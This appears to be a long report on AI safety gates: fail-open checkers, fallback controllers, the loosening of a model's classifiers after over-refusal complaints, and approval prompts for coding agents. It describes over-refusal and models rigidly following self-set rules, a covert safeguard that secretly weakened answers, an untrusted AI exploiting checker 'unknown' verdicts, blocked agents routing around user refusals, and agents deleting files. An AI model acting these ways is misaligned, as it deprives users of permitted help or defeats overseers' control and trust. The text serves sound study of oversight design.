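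Their own test suggests that rule could block many safe requests. Of the model's 927 answers, 93 were not in the required format. Under their stated rule, the filter should have blocked all 93 requests, but the software extracted a decision from the badly formatted answers instead. The reported false rejection rate was 3 percent. If the format errors were spread evenly over safe and unsafe requests, strict blocking would have raised it to about 13 percent. Extracting the decision was sensible, but the low rate depends on a more lenient failure rule than the one in the design. The test also used synthetic requests and did not include systematic attacks on the filter.

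The time limit matters as much as the failure rule. Five percent of the answers took longer than about 2.4 seconds, so cutting the limit to 2 seconds would leave more than 5 percent of requests without a verdict. Developers would notice at once if the filter failed closed, but if it failed open, those requests would go through unchecked, the service would get faster, and probably nobody would complain. An engineer could weaken the gate this way while believing they had only made it faster.

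### Why the unknown verdict is harder

An outage affects easy and difficult outputs alike, and when it ends, the checker can try again. But some outputs are too complicated for a formal checker to check within its limits, so it returns an unknown verdict, and trying again with the same limits usually won't help.

Suppose a formal checker returns "unknown" for 2 percent of safe outputs and half of the hazards. Among 10,000 outputs a day with 10 hazards, about 200 safe outputs and 5 hazards get an "unknown" verdict. If the gate fails open, allowing these outputs through, half of all hazards pass. Every proof the checker has issued is still valid, but the guarantee doesn't cover the unknown outputs, which in this example are about 24 times as likely to be hazards as the average output.

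Failing open could be worse if the AI system behind the gate is untrusted, as the gatekeeper proposal assumes. Such a system may be able to choose how complicated its outputs are. Pérez-Acle's programs that defeat a checker show that there is always something it can't settle, and a fail-open rule would let every such output through. Like the attacker who blocks a revocation check, the AI system could then cause the failure that lets it pass. The system need not intend to deceive. If developers reward it for outputs that get through, and complicated ones get through more often, training can favour complexity.

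Failing closed, or rejecting any output the checker can't verify, preserves the guarantee but blocks work that is too complex to check. The most valuable outputs may be blocked most often, since new designs are often more complicated than familiar ones. One advantage of failing closed is that it rewards people and AI systems for producing work that is easy to check, for instance by splitting a program into simpler parts. But if no simpler version would work, whoever needs the output has a strong reason to ask for an override or a looser specification.

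It would help to record outages separately from "unknown" verdicts, where the checker ran but could not decide. If a gate logs both as "checker unavailable", an administrator who switches it to fail-open to keep work moving during an outage also releases every output with an unknown verdict.

### Handing over to something simpler

A gate can sometimes do better than releasing or blocking an output by substituting an action already shown to be safe. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s for control systems. The machine normally runs on a complicated controller that performs well but can't be fully verified. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a switch decides which is in charge. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controls used the older and better-understood control laws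 of the 747.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe, and let $F(x,a)$ contain every state that the machine could pass through before the next decision if it takes action $a$ in state $x$. The switch accepts the complicated controller's action only if

$$F(x,a)\subseteq R.$$

If the machine starts in $R$, an accepted action keeps it there. If the checker rejects the action, returns "unknown" or doesn't finish in time, the simple controller takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. An unknown verdict therefore reduces performance but not safety. The guarantee requires a correct simple controller, a reliable switch and a sound way of calculating $R$, but it doesn't require the complicated controller to be trustworthy.

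The stopping distance has to include how far the car travels while waiting for the checker's verdict. Waiting one second would have raised the stopping distance of Uber's test car from about 27 metres to 46. Braking is a safe fallback only if the road is clear for that distance.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. The gate checks each action against a mission that an authorised person has signed, and fails closed if, for instance, a field is missing, the gate's information is out of date or the checking software has an error. A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that the robot's controller must never carry out the language model's raw command merely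 because the gate has crashed.

Even a fallback needs conditions on its use. In an early test, the people who wrote the mission let the robot return to base but forgot to require a low battery. The gate accepted an unwanted return because the written policy allowed it, and rejected the same action once they added the condition. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that false warnings could keep a robot stopped and that the gate has no protection against someone who overwhelms it with traffic. In their tests, the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models produced, but they have not yet tried it in a robot simulator.

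For software without a moving body, *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a "degraded-safe mode". If a less important safeguard fails, the AI system is still allowed to do low-risk tasks such as looking up information, but not to combine information from different fields. The paper describes only a design, and its results are expected outcomes rather than measurements. Some AI providers do something comparable when they send flagged requests to a weaker model.

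A good fallback also reduces the pressure to bypass or weaken the gate, because people lose less when they get the fallback instead of the output they wanted. If a robot's fallback is to stand still in a corridor, and this happens several times a day, the loss is large and its owners will probably look for a way to make it stop less often.

### When stopping is also dangerous

All these designs need an action that is known to be safe, and sometimes there isn't one. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusing access may no longer be a sufficient safety principle for cars, planes and connected devices. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes whenever its checker times out may be hit from behind. In the warfarin trial, blocking prescriptions delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately.

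Whether a safe fallback exists can depend on the circumstances as well as the machine. At the imaginary DNA laboratory, not making a sequence is normally safe and only causes a delay. But during an epidemic, an "unknown" verdict from the checker could hold up a vaccine. A formal gate can't resolve this by failing closed, because its specification covers the harm the sequence might do but probably not the harm of going without it.

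Somebody then has to compare the two risks on weak evidence. They can at least do this before an emergency, separately for each kind of action, and name someone other than the schedule owner who may release an output without a proof. Otherwise whoever is on duty when the checker fails will have to decide, knowing who is waiting for the output but not how dangerous it is.

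## Overblocking complaints and the loosening of AI filters

A company can change its AI filter for every user at once, and outsiders usually notice only that it blocks more or less. Anthropic documented in unusual detail how it changed the filters on Claude Fable 5, a language model it released on 9 June 2026. Over the next five months, users pushed the company to block less, while the US government's reaction to a gap in the filters led Anthropic to block more.

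### A wide margin at launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic put the public version behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests or answers about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers learn from examples and prove nothing, so they are not formal gates. When a classifier flagged something in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

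Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In this case, the wish to release early led to a stricter gate, which mostly hindered people who worked in the blocked fields.

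Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, and the rate for a particular group of users could be far higher or lower. For example, if 4 percent of sessions came from biologists who were blocked every time, and nobody else was blocked, the average would be 4 percent.

Independent testers found that the blocks were concentrated in certain subjects, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. The classifiers must have blocked at least 37 percent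 of those questions.

Complaints began at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and security. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a second-hand account, reports that one user asked Anthropic to allow use of the model for laboratory management software that does no research. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

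### The hidden safeguard

The fiercest complaints concerned a safeguard that Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, its 319-page safety report on the model.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while sabotaging others who tried to do it. Anthropic had defended the safeguard as a way to avoid helping the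 developers most willing to break its terms.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." By 11 June, the company's revised *System Card* (2026) described flagged requests as going visibly to an Opus model, as they do in the other blocked fields.

The change let users recognise a block, but it did not loosen the filters. Anthropic still blocked some AI-development work, and the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. When a filter quietly weakens an answer, users can't tell a false rejection from a poor model, so they can't report it, and the developer loses complaints that might have helped it correct the filter.

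### An order that led to more blocking

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

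Anthropic argued that the gap was minor because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It said the work was routine defence that the filter blocked only because of the safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but comparing other models is a sensible way to test whether the gap gave anyone a new ability.

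Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier caught something the old one missed, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as a stricter threshold would. Anthropic gave no figure for these extra false rejections. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

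The order shows how an outside authority can make a gate's misses damaging to its owner. It took Anthropic's best public model off the market for 19 days over a gap that, by the company's account, had exposed no new capability. After that, Anthropic had good reason to accept many more false rejections to avoid another such report.

### Three rounds of loosening

In early August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block, to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help with far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

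The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes this as loosening the guardrails. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from those that could be used for good or harm. Both can be true, and the 85 percent drop in diverted requests doesn't show how much of each there was. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150. Those 150 might include all 10 dangerous requests or only 2, and users would see the same improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement didn't give the rate of missed hazards before or after the change.

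A real improvement is plausible, because a question about a blood test is usually easy to distinguish from one about modifying a virus. But Anthropic has described the 85 percent figure in two ways. In August, it was the fall in all biology fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced an updated model, described it as the fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two would be equal only if blocks on other biology requests had fallen by the same share or had been too few to affect the total.

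The cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also intervened about 60 percent less often per session with Fable 5.1. This time Anthropic said that part of the drop came from narrowing what the safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. Two months earlier, the company had trained a classifier to block a technique that made the model identify vulnerabilities. If that work was as low-risk as Anthropic claimed in June, allowing it was reasonable and the July tightening had prevented very little harm.

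According to the September system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, yet expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. It defined false positives as uses that the classifier blocks but is not meant to block. A harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose therefore doesn't count as a false positive, although the user loses just as much.

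Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing found about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considered the safeguards equally robust. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent.

| Change in 2026 | Effect on users | Threshold, scope or checker | What outsiders could tell |
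|---|---|---|---|
| June: AI-development safeguard made visible | They see when it acts | None of these; only the response to a flagged request changed | Each user can see a block |
| July: new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests blocked | Better at catching one technique, and stricter in general | CAISI tested it; the announcement gave no figure for added false rejections |
| August: new biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Probably a better checker with a less cautious boundary | Fewer blocks, but not whether it missed more hazards |
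| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions | Narrower scope, and by Anthropic's account a better checker | The change of scope, but not its share of the fall |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | The percentages fit any of the three | Fewer blocks, with robustness on the company's word |

The June safeguard drew complaints again in late November, when several users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that the company denied this and blamed some of the incidents on an overcautious model. According to Soha's Vietnamese news report, *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Edwin Arbus, speaking for Anthropic, said that Claude sometimes followed rules it had set itself too rigidly during long tasks. He also said the company had limited Fable 5.2's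 ability to do AI research, but not by secretly sabotaging anyone's work.

One of the accusers, the startup founder Pietro Schirano, made a tool called DoNotSabotage that keeps his work from being sent to Claude. The evidence for sabotage was weak. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that a chatbot will nearly always apologise when a user accuses it of something, even if it made the right choice. But he thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. A developer that has hidden a gate once will find it harder to persuade users that a later mistake was unintentional.

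### How researchers measure over-refusal

False rejections by a language model or its filters are usually called over-refusal. To measure it, researchers send the model harmless requests and count the refusals. They also need to test harmful requests, because otherwise a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score.

*XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and, for comparison, 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use alarming words in an innocent sense, as in a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, and found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. We'd expect this if the models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

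More recent benchmarks cover more kinds of request or more closely resemble real work. *FalseReject* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, and tests of 29 models showed that over-refusal persisted. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words about 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They also refused more often when told that the work was authorised.

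None of these rates predicts how often an ordinary user will be blocked, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause refusals. Fallback rates in real use don't have that problem, but they depend on who uses the model. If biologists stop using a model after a week of blocks, its fallback rate drops even though the filter hasn't changed.

Testing is also harder when the company that owns the gate can retune it at any time. In June, some evaluators had to search separate logs to find out whether each answer came from Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

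### OpenAI's move away from refusals

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in its Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, it put more emphasis on intellectual freedom and instructed models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive or controversial. Models still had to withhold some content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons. Outsiders could compare this version with the previous one, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's classifiers, but the text alone doesn't show how closely a model follows it.

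In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle dangerous requests. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a choice between full help and refusal works badly when the same question could come from a student or an attacker. Their method judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intention. During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, $h$, and one for safety, $s$, and the reward is

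$$r=h\,s.$$

A detailed answer that would help an attacker gets almost no reward because its safety score $s$ is near zero. A bare refusal is safe but has a low helpfulness score $h$. The model therefore does best by giving as much help as the safety policy allows, for example by explaining a principle without the quantities needed to apply it. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and reported that answers became safer and more helpful, especially for dual-use questions.

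If those results hold, this is better than moving the threshold, because the model can give a partial answer instead of only blocking or allowing. However, the tests were OpenAI's own, and partial answers make over-refusal harder to count. A benchmark that counts only refusals can give a model a perfect score even if a toxicologist never gets the number she needs. A partial answer also resembles Anthropic's hidden safeguard if the user isn't told that something was left out. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to explain its refusals.

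OpenAI has since tightened and loosened its safeguards too. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025, and it then made ChatGPT more cautious about mental health. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the added caution had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that new tools would let OpenAI safely relax most of the restrictions.

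### Visible and invisible costs

Complaints about overblocking deserve serious attention. If a hospital's security team can't get help with a vulnerability, an attacker may find it first. Overblocking can also leave patients without a clear explanation of a test result and delay researchers working on treatments. Anthropic notes that work on vaccines and some drugs requires handling the dangerous agents or toxins involved. A blocked user may also switch to a model with weaker safeguards or none, where the first developer can't help them or notice misuse. It is unknown how often this happens, but Anthropic found that other models could do the work in the Amazon report, which suggests that the alternatives are good enough for some tasks.

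Overblocking can cost users money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and it chose the categories with the fewest false positives. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

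Anthropic, however, assessed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. As with the warfarin block, nobody can identify the people a filter protects, so the feedback a company uses to adjust its filter will come mostly from blocked users.

Anthropic loosened its filters on health questions first and kept blocking virology and exploit development, where mistakes could be much worse. That order suggests it did more than respond to the loudest complaints. An outside body, such as a government institute, could provide better evidence by running the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests and reporting how many each one missed. It could publish those two numbers without publishing the requests.

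### Access for vetted users

A developer can also reduce false rejections by exempting vetted users from the gate. In this report's terms, the exemption is a waiver granted in advance. Anthropic was doing this on a small scale in 2025, after examining each user's organisation, compliance with its policies and information security.

Users exempted from Fable 5's blocks on certain fields get access to the Mythos version. By November 2026, two programmes offered this access, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the cybersecurity programme expanded in October into three tiers, so that a security team can apply for the level its work requires. OpenAI announced a special-access programme for life-science research alongside GPT-5 and began one for cybersecurity in February 2026.

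Such programmes can also raise the share of the general gate's blocks that catch real hazards. The hypothetical gate with a 5 percent false rejection rate blocks about 500 safe outputs and 10 hazardous ones a day. If vetted users account for 300 of the 500, exempting them raises that share from about 2 to 5 percent. The gate stays the same for everyone else, and the people with the strongest professional reasons to demand a looser one have less need to do so.

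But those people are also best able to recognise and explain a false rejection. Once they have their own access, the gate's owner may hear less about the remaining mistakes. The exemption also depends on vetting, but a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account gets the same access as everyone else in an approved organisation.

Applicants have to wait for access and give up some privacy. In June, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access "in the coming weeks", but in September it had enrolled only the first participants. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default data retention period of 30 days, with exceptions for some customers, which is awkward for a company with secret drug candidates or unpatched vulnerabilities. An independent researcher may have the same harmless question as a large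 drug company but no practical way to prove that it is harmless.

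## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

Anyone who uses a coding agent can weaken its approval prompts in seconds, whereas only Anthropic can retune the filters on Fable 5. The agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, usually with the user's full access. Before it runs a command that might do damage, it shows the user the command and waits for a decision. The user can approve or refuse it, or choose "don't ask again", which lets similar commands run without a prompt from then on. They can also turn the prompts off entirely, which programmers call YOLO mode.

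Turning approval prompts off bypasses the safety gate, while choosing "don't ask again" weakens it by exempting some actions from approval, and these exemptions tend to last. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 AI agent products. They point out that standing permissions steadily expand what an agent may do, and that no product has a good way to reduce them.

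### What users do with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 999 in 1,000 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Users also refused 39 percent of plans, as mentioned earlier.

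Users' settings are better evidence of pressure to bypass or weaken approval prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The 62 percent is hard to interpret because it combines people who exempted some commands with people who turned off every prompt.

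By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had also written a standing rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program. Anthropic considers that nearly equivalent to allowing everything, since a program can delete files as easily as a shell command can, but users who write such a rule may believe they have exempted only one tool.

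Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve coding agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights, which would be a sensible way to focus their attention if they really do it.

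Deadlines also affected how carefully people read. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." He would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. This fits Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, and here the reviewer is also the person responsible for the deadline. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey probably overstates how carefully people read.

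### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested users' attention to permission prompts through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without running anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode".

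The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the automated check stopped 937 (89 percent). The other figures in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 5 percent of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so they were a poor backup for it.

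Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, and the decline is clearer than the one Ancker and colleagues found among doctors. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the vendor placed the commands at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

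There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6 percent figure applies to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer working on her employer's database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, which may have been easier for the automated check to catch. It did not report how many of the testers' harmless commands the check would have blocked. Still, to match the check's result, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands in real work as they did in the study.

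Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer if the system flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode.

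### Replacing the user with a classifier

In auto mode, the agent can still read files and edit those inside the project without a check, and version control lets the user review the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project normally go to a classifier, a language model with a list of things to block. This classifier is the two-stage gate described earlier. Its slower second stage cut false rejections to 0.4 percent but raised missed hazards to 17 percent of 52 real cases.

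With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between roughly 9 and 30 percent. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases through employees refusing an action or somebody flagging it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might overwrite the code's recorded history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

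Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of such decisions, partly because an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. Anthropic addresses this risk by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

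A blocked agent looks for another route, though its instructions forbid working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it has no way to ask, it stops. This limits how long an agent can keep trying. It also returns control to someone who may have stopped reading prompts long ago, though that many blocks give them an unusually good reason to start reading them again.

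Letting the agent look for another route can also make it unclear what a refusal covers. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that command alone or to anything that requires the password.

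### A better gate or a looser one

Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what its classifier replaces. Anthropic wrote in March that it was a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent without prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

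For the average user, auto mode is probably the better gate. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, manual approval could stop at most 75 percent of them, because a quarter of sessions start with the prompts off. The real figure is surely lower, since users miss some dangerous actions even with the prompts on. The classifier stopped about 83 percent of the 52 real cases. But a careful engineer who accepts the new default without thinking gets a weaker gate than before.

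Auto mode also ignores users' broadest standing permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, so the classifier checks commands that users had exempted from review. These permissions apply again when the user switches to another mode. The classifier is supposed to block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes little effort but is a deliberate step.

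Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. The added information may have made the classifier more accurate, but Anthropic gave no new false rejection rate, so part of the gain may have come from stricter blocking.

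Commercial pressure favours fewer interruptions. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. These customers chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, but managers will notice the figure. At the payroll company Gusto, engineers had been moving toward turning off permission checks entirely because of the prompts, and the company adopted auto mode to stop this.

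### What the prompt leaves out

People approve harmful commands through inattention, but also because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

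One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection because it blocked the agent from removing duplicate files. This removed the protection for all deletions, not just those of duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files, and ask permission to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated requests like these push users to disable the sandbox.

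Like accident reports, these cases can't be used to measure how much a bypass raises the risk. Automatic approval contributed to 28 percent of them, and 25 percent of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures doesn't mean that bypassing makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and 83 of them describe weaknesses that were not shown to have harmed anyone.

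Giving users better information can reduce unsafe approvals, though it involves a tradeoff. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in office tasks. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The file name and the recipient both look fine. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests, even though half of the requests they saw were unsafe. With a prompt that restated the user's instruction and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps, they approved 24.2 percent of the unsafe requests.

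Most of that improvement came from having more facts. Participants who got the same facts as a chronological log approved 32.5 percent of the unsafe requests, and the difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance. The new prompt raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. Over 50 prompts, the delay would add about 14 minutes, enough to tempt a busy programmer to turn the prompts off.

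### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed each action. In the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

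The group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that reviewed each action individually and 54 percent for the group with a model. Of these two differences, only the one with individual review was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules only postponed the decision. When prompted about unrequested actions, participants approved 67 percent of them, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

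It isn't clear why they approved so many. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The categories were also broad, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked a taxi the user needed. But the breadth of the categories can't explain the choices about private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked only unrequested actions. There, 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask", though they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try. No real money or messages were at stake, so the study is better evidence of how people use such rules than of how often they would approve these actions in real life.

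In the group with a model, it referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. An accurate checker can therefore lose much of its benefit when a person decides whether to allow the actions it flags.

Narrower permissions look more promising. An ordinary "always allow" for a file-search tool covers every folder the tool can reach. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers more limited permissions. For example, it can allow searches within the current project and ask again if the agent goes outside it. In a study with 16 people, participants granted standing permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. The limited permissions let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions proceed without another prompt. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always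 Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, so offering a safer version makes sense.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode flagged six and an ordinary "always allow" flagged none. The comparison makes auto mode look worse than it is, because Li and colleagues used their own definition of exceeding authorisation, which doesn't require harm, and they acknowledge that auto mode is meant to catch actions that are risky in themselves. But auto mode did let an agent that had been working in one project delete a folder in another. ConLeash's 278 correct flags would mean five or six prompts per session, and a replay can't show whether developers would read them.

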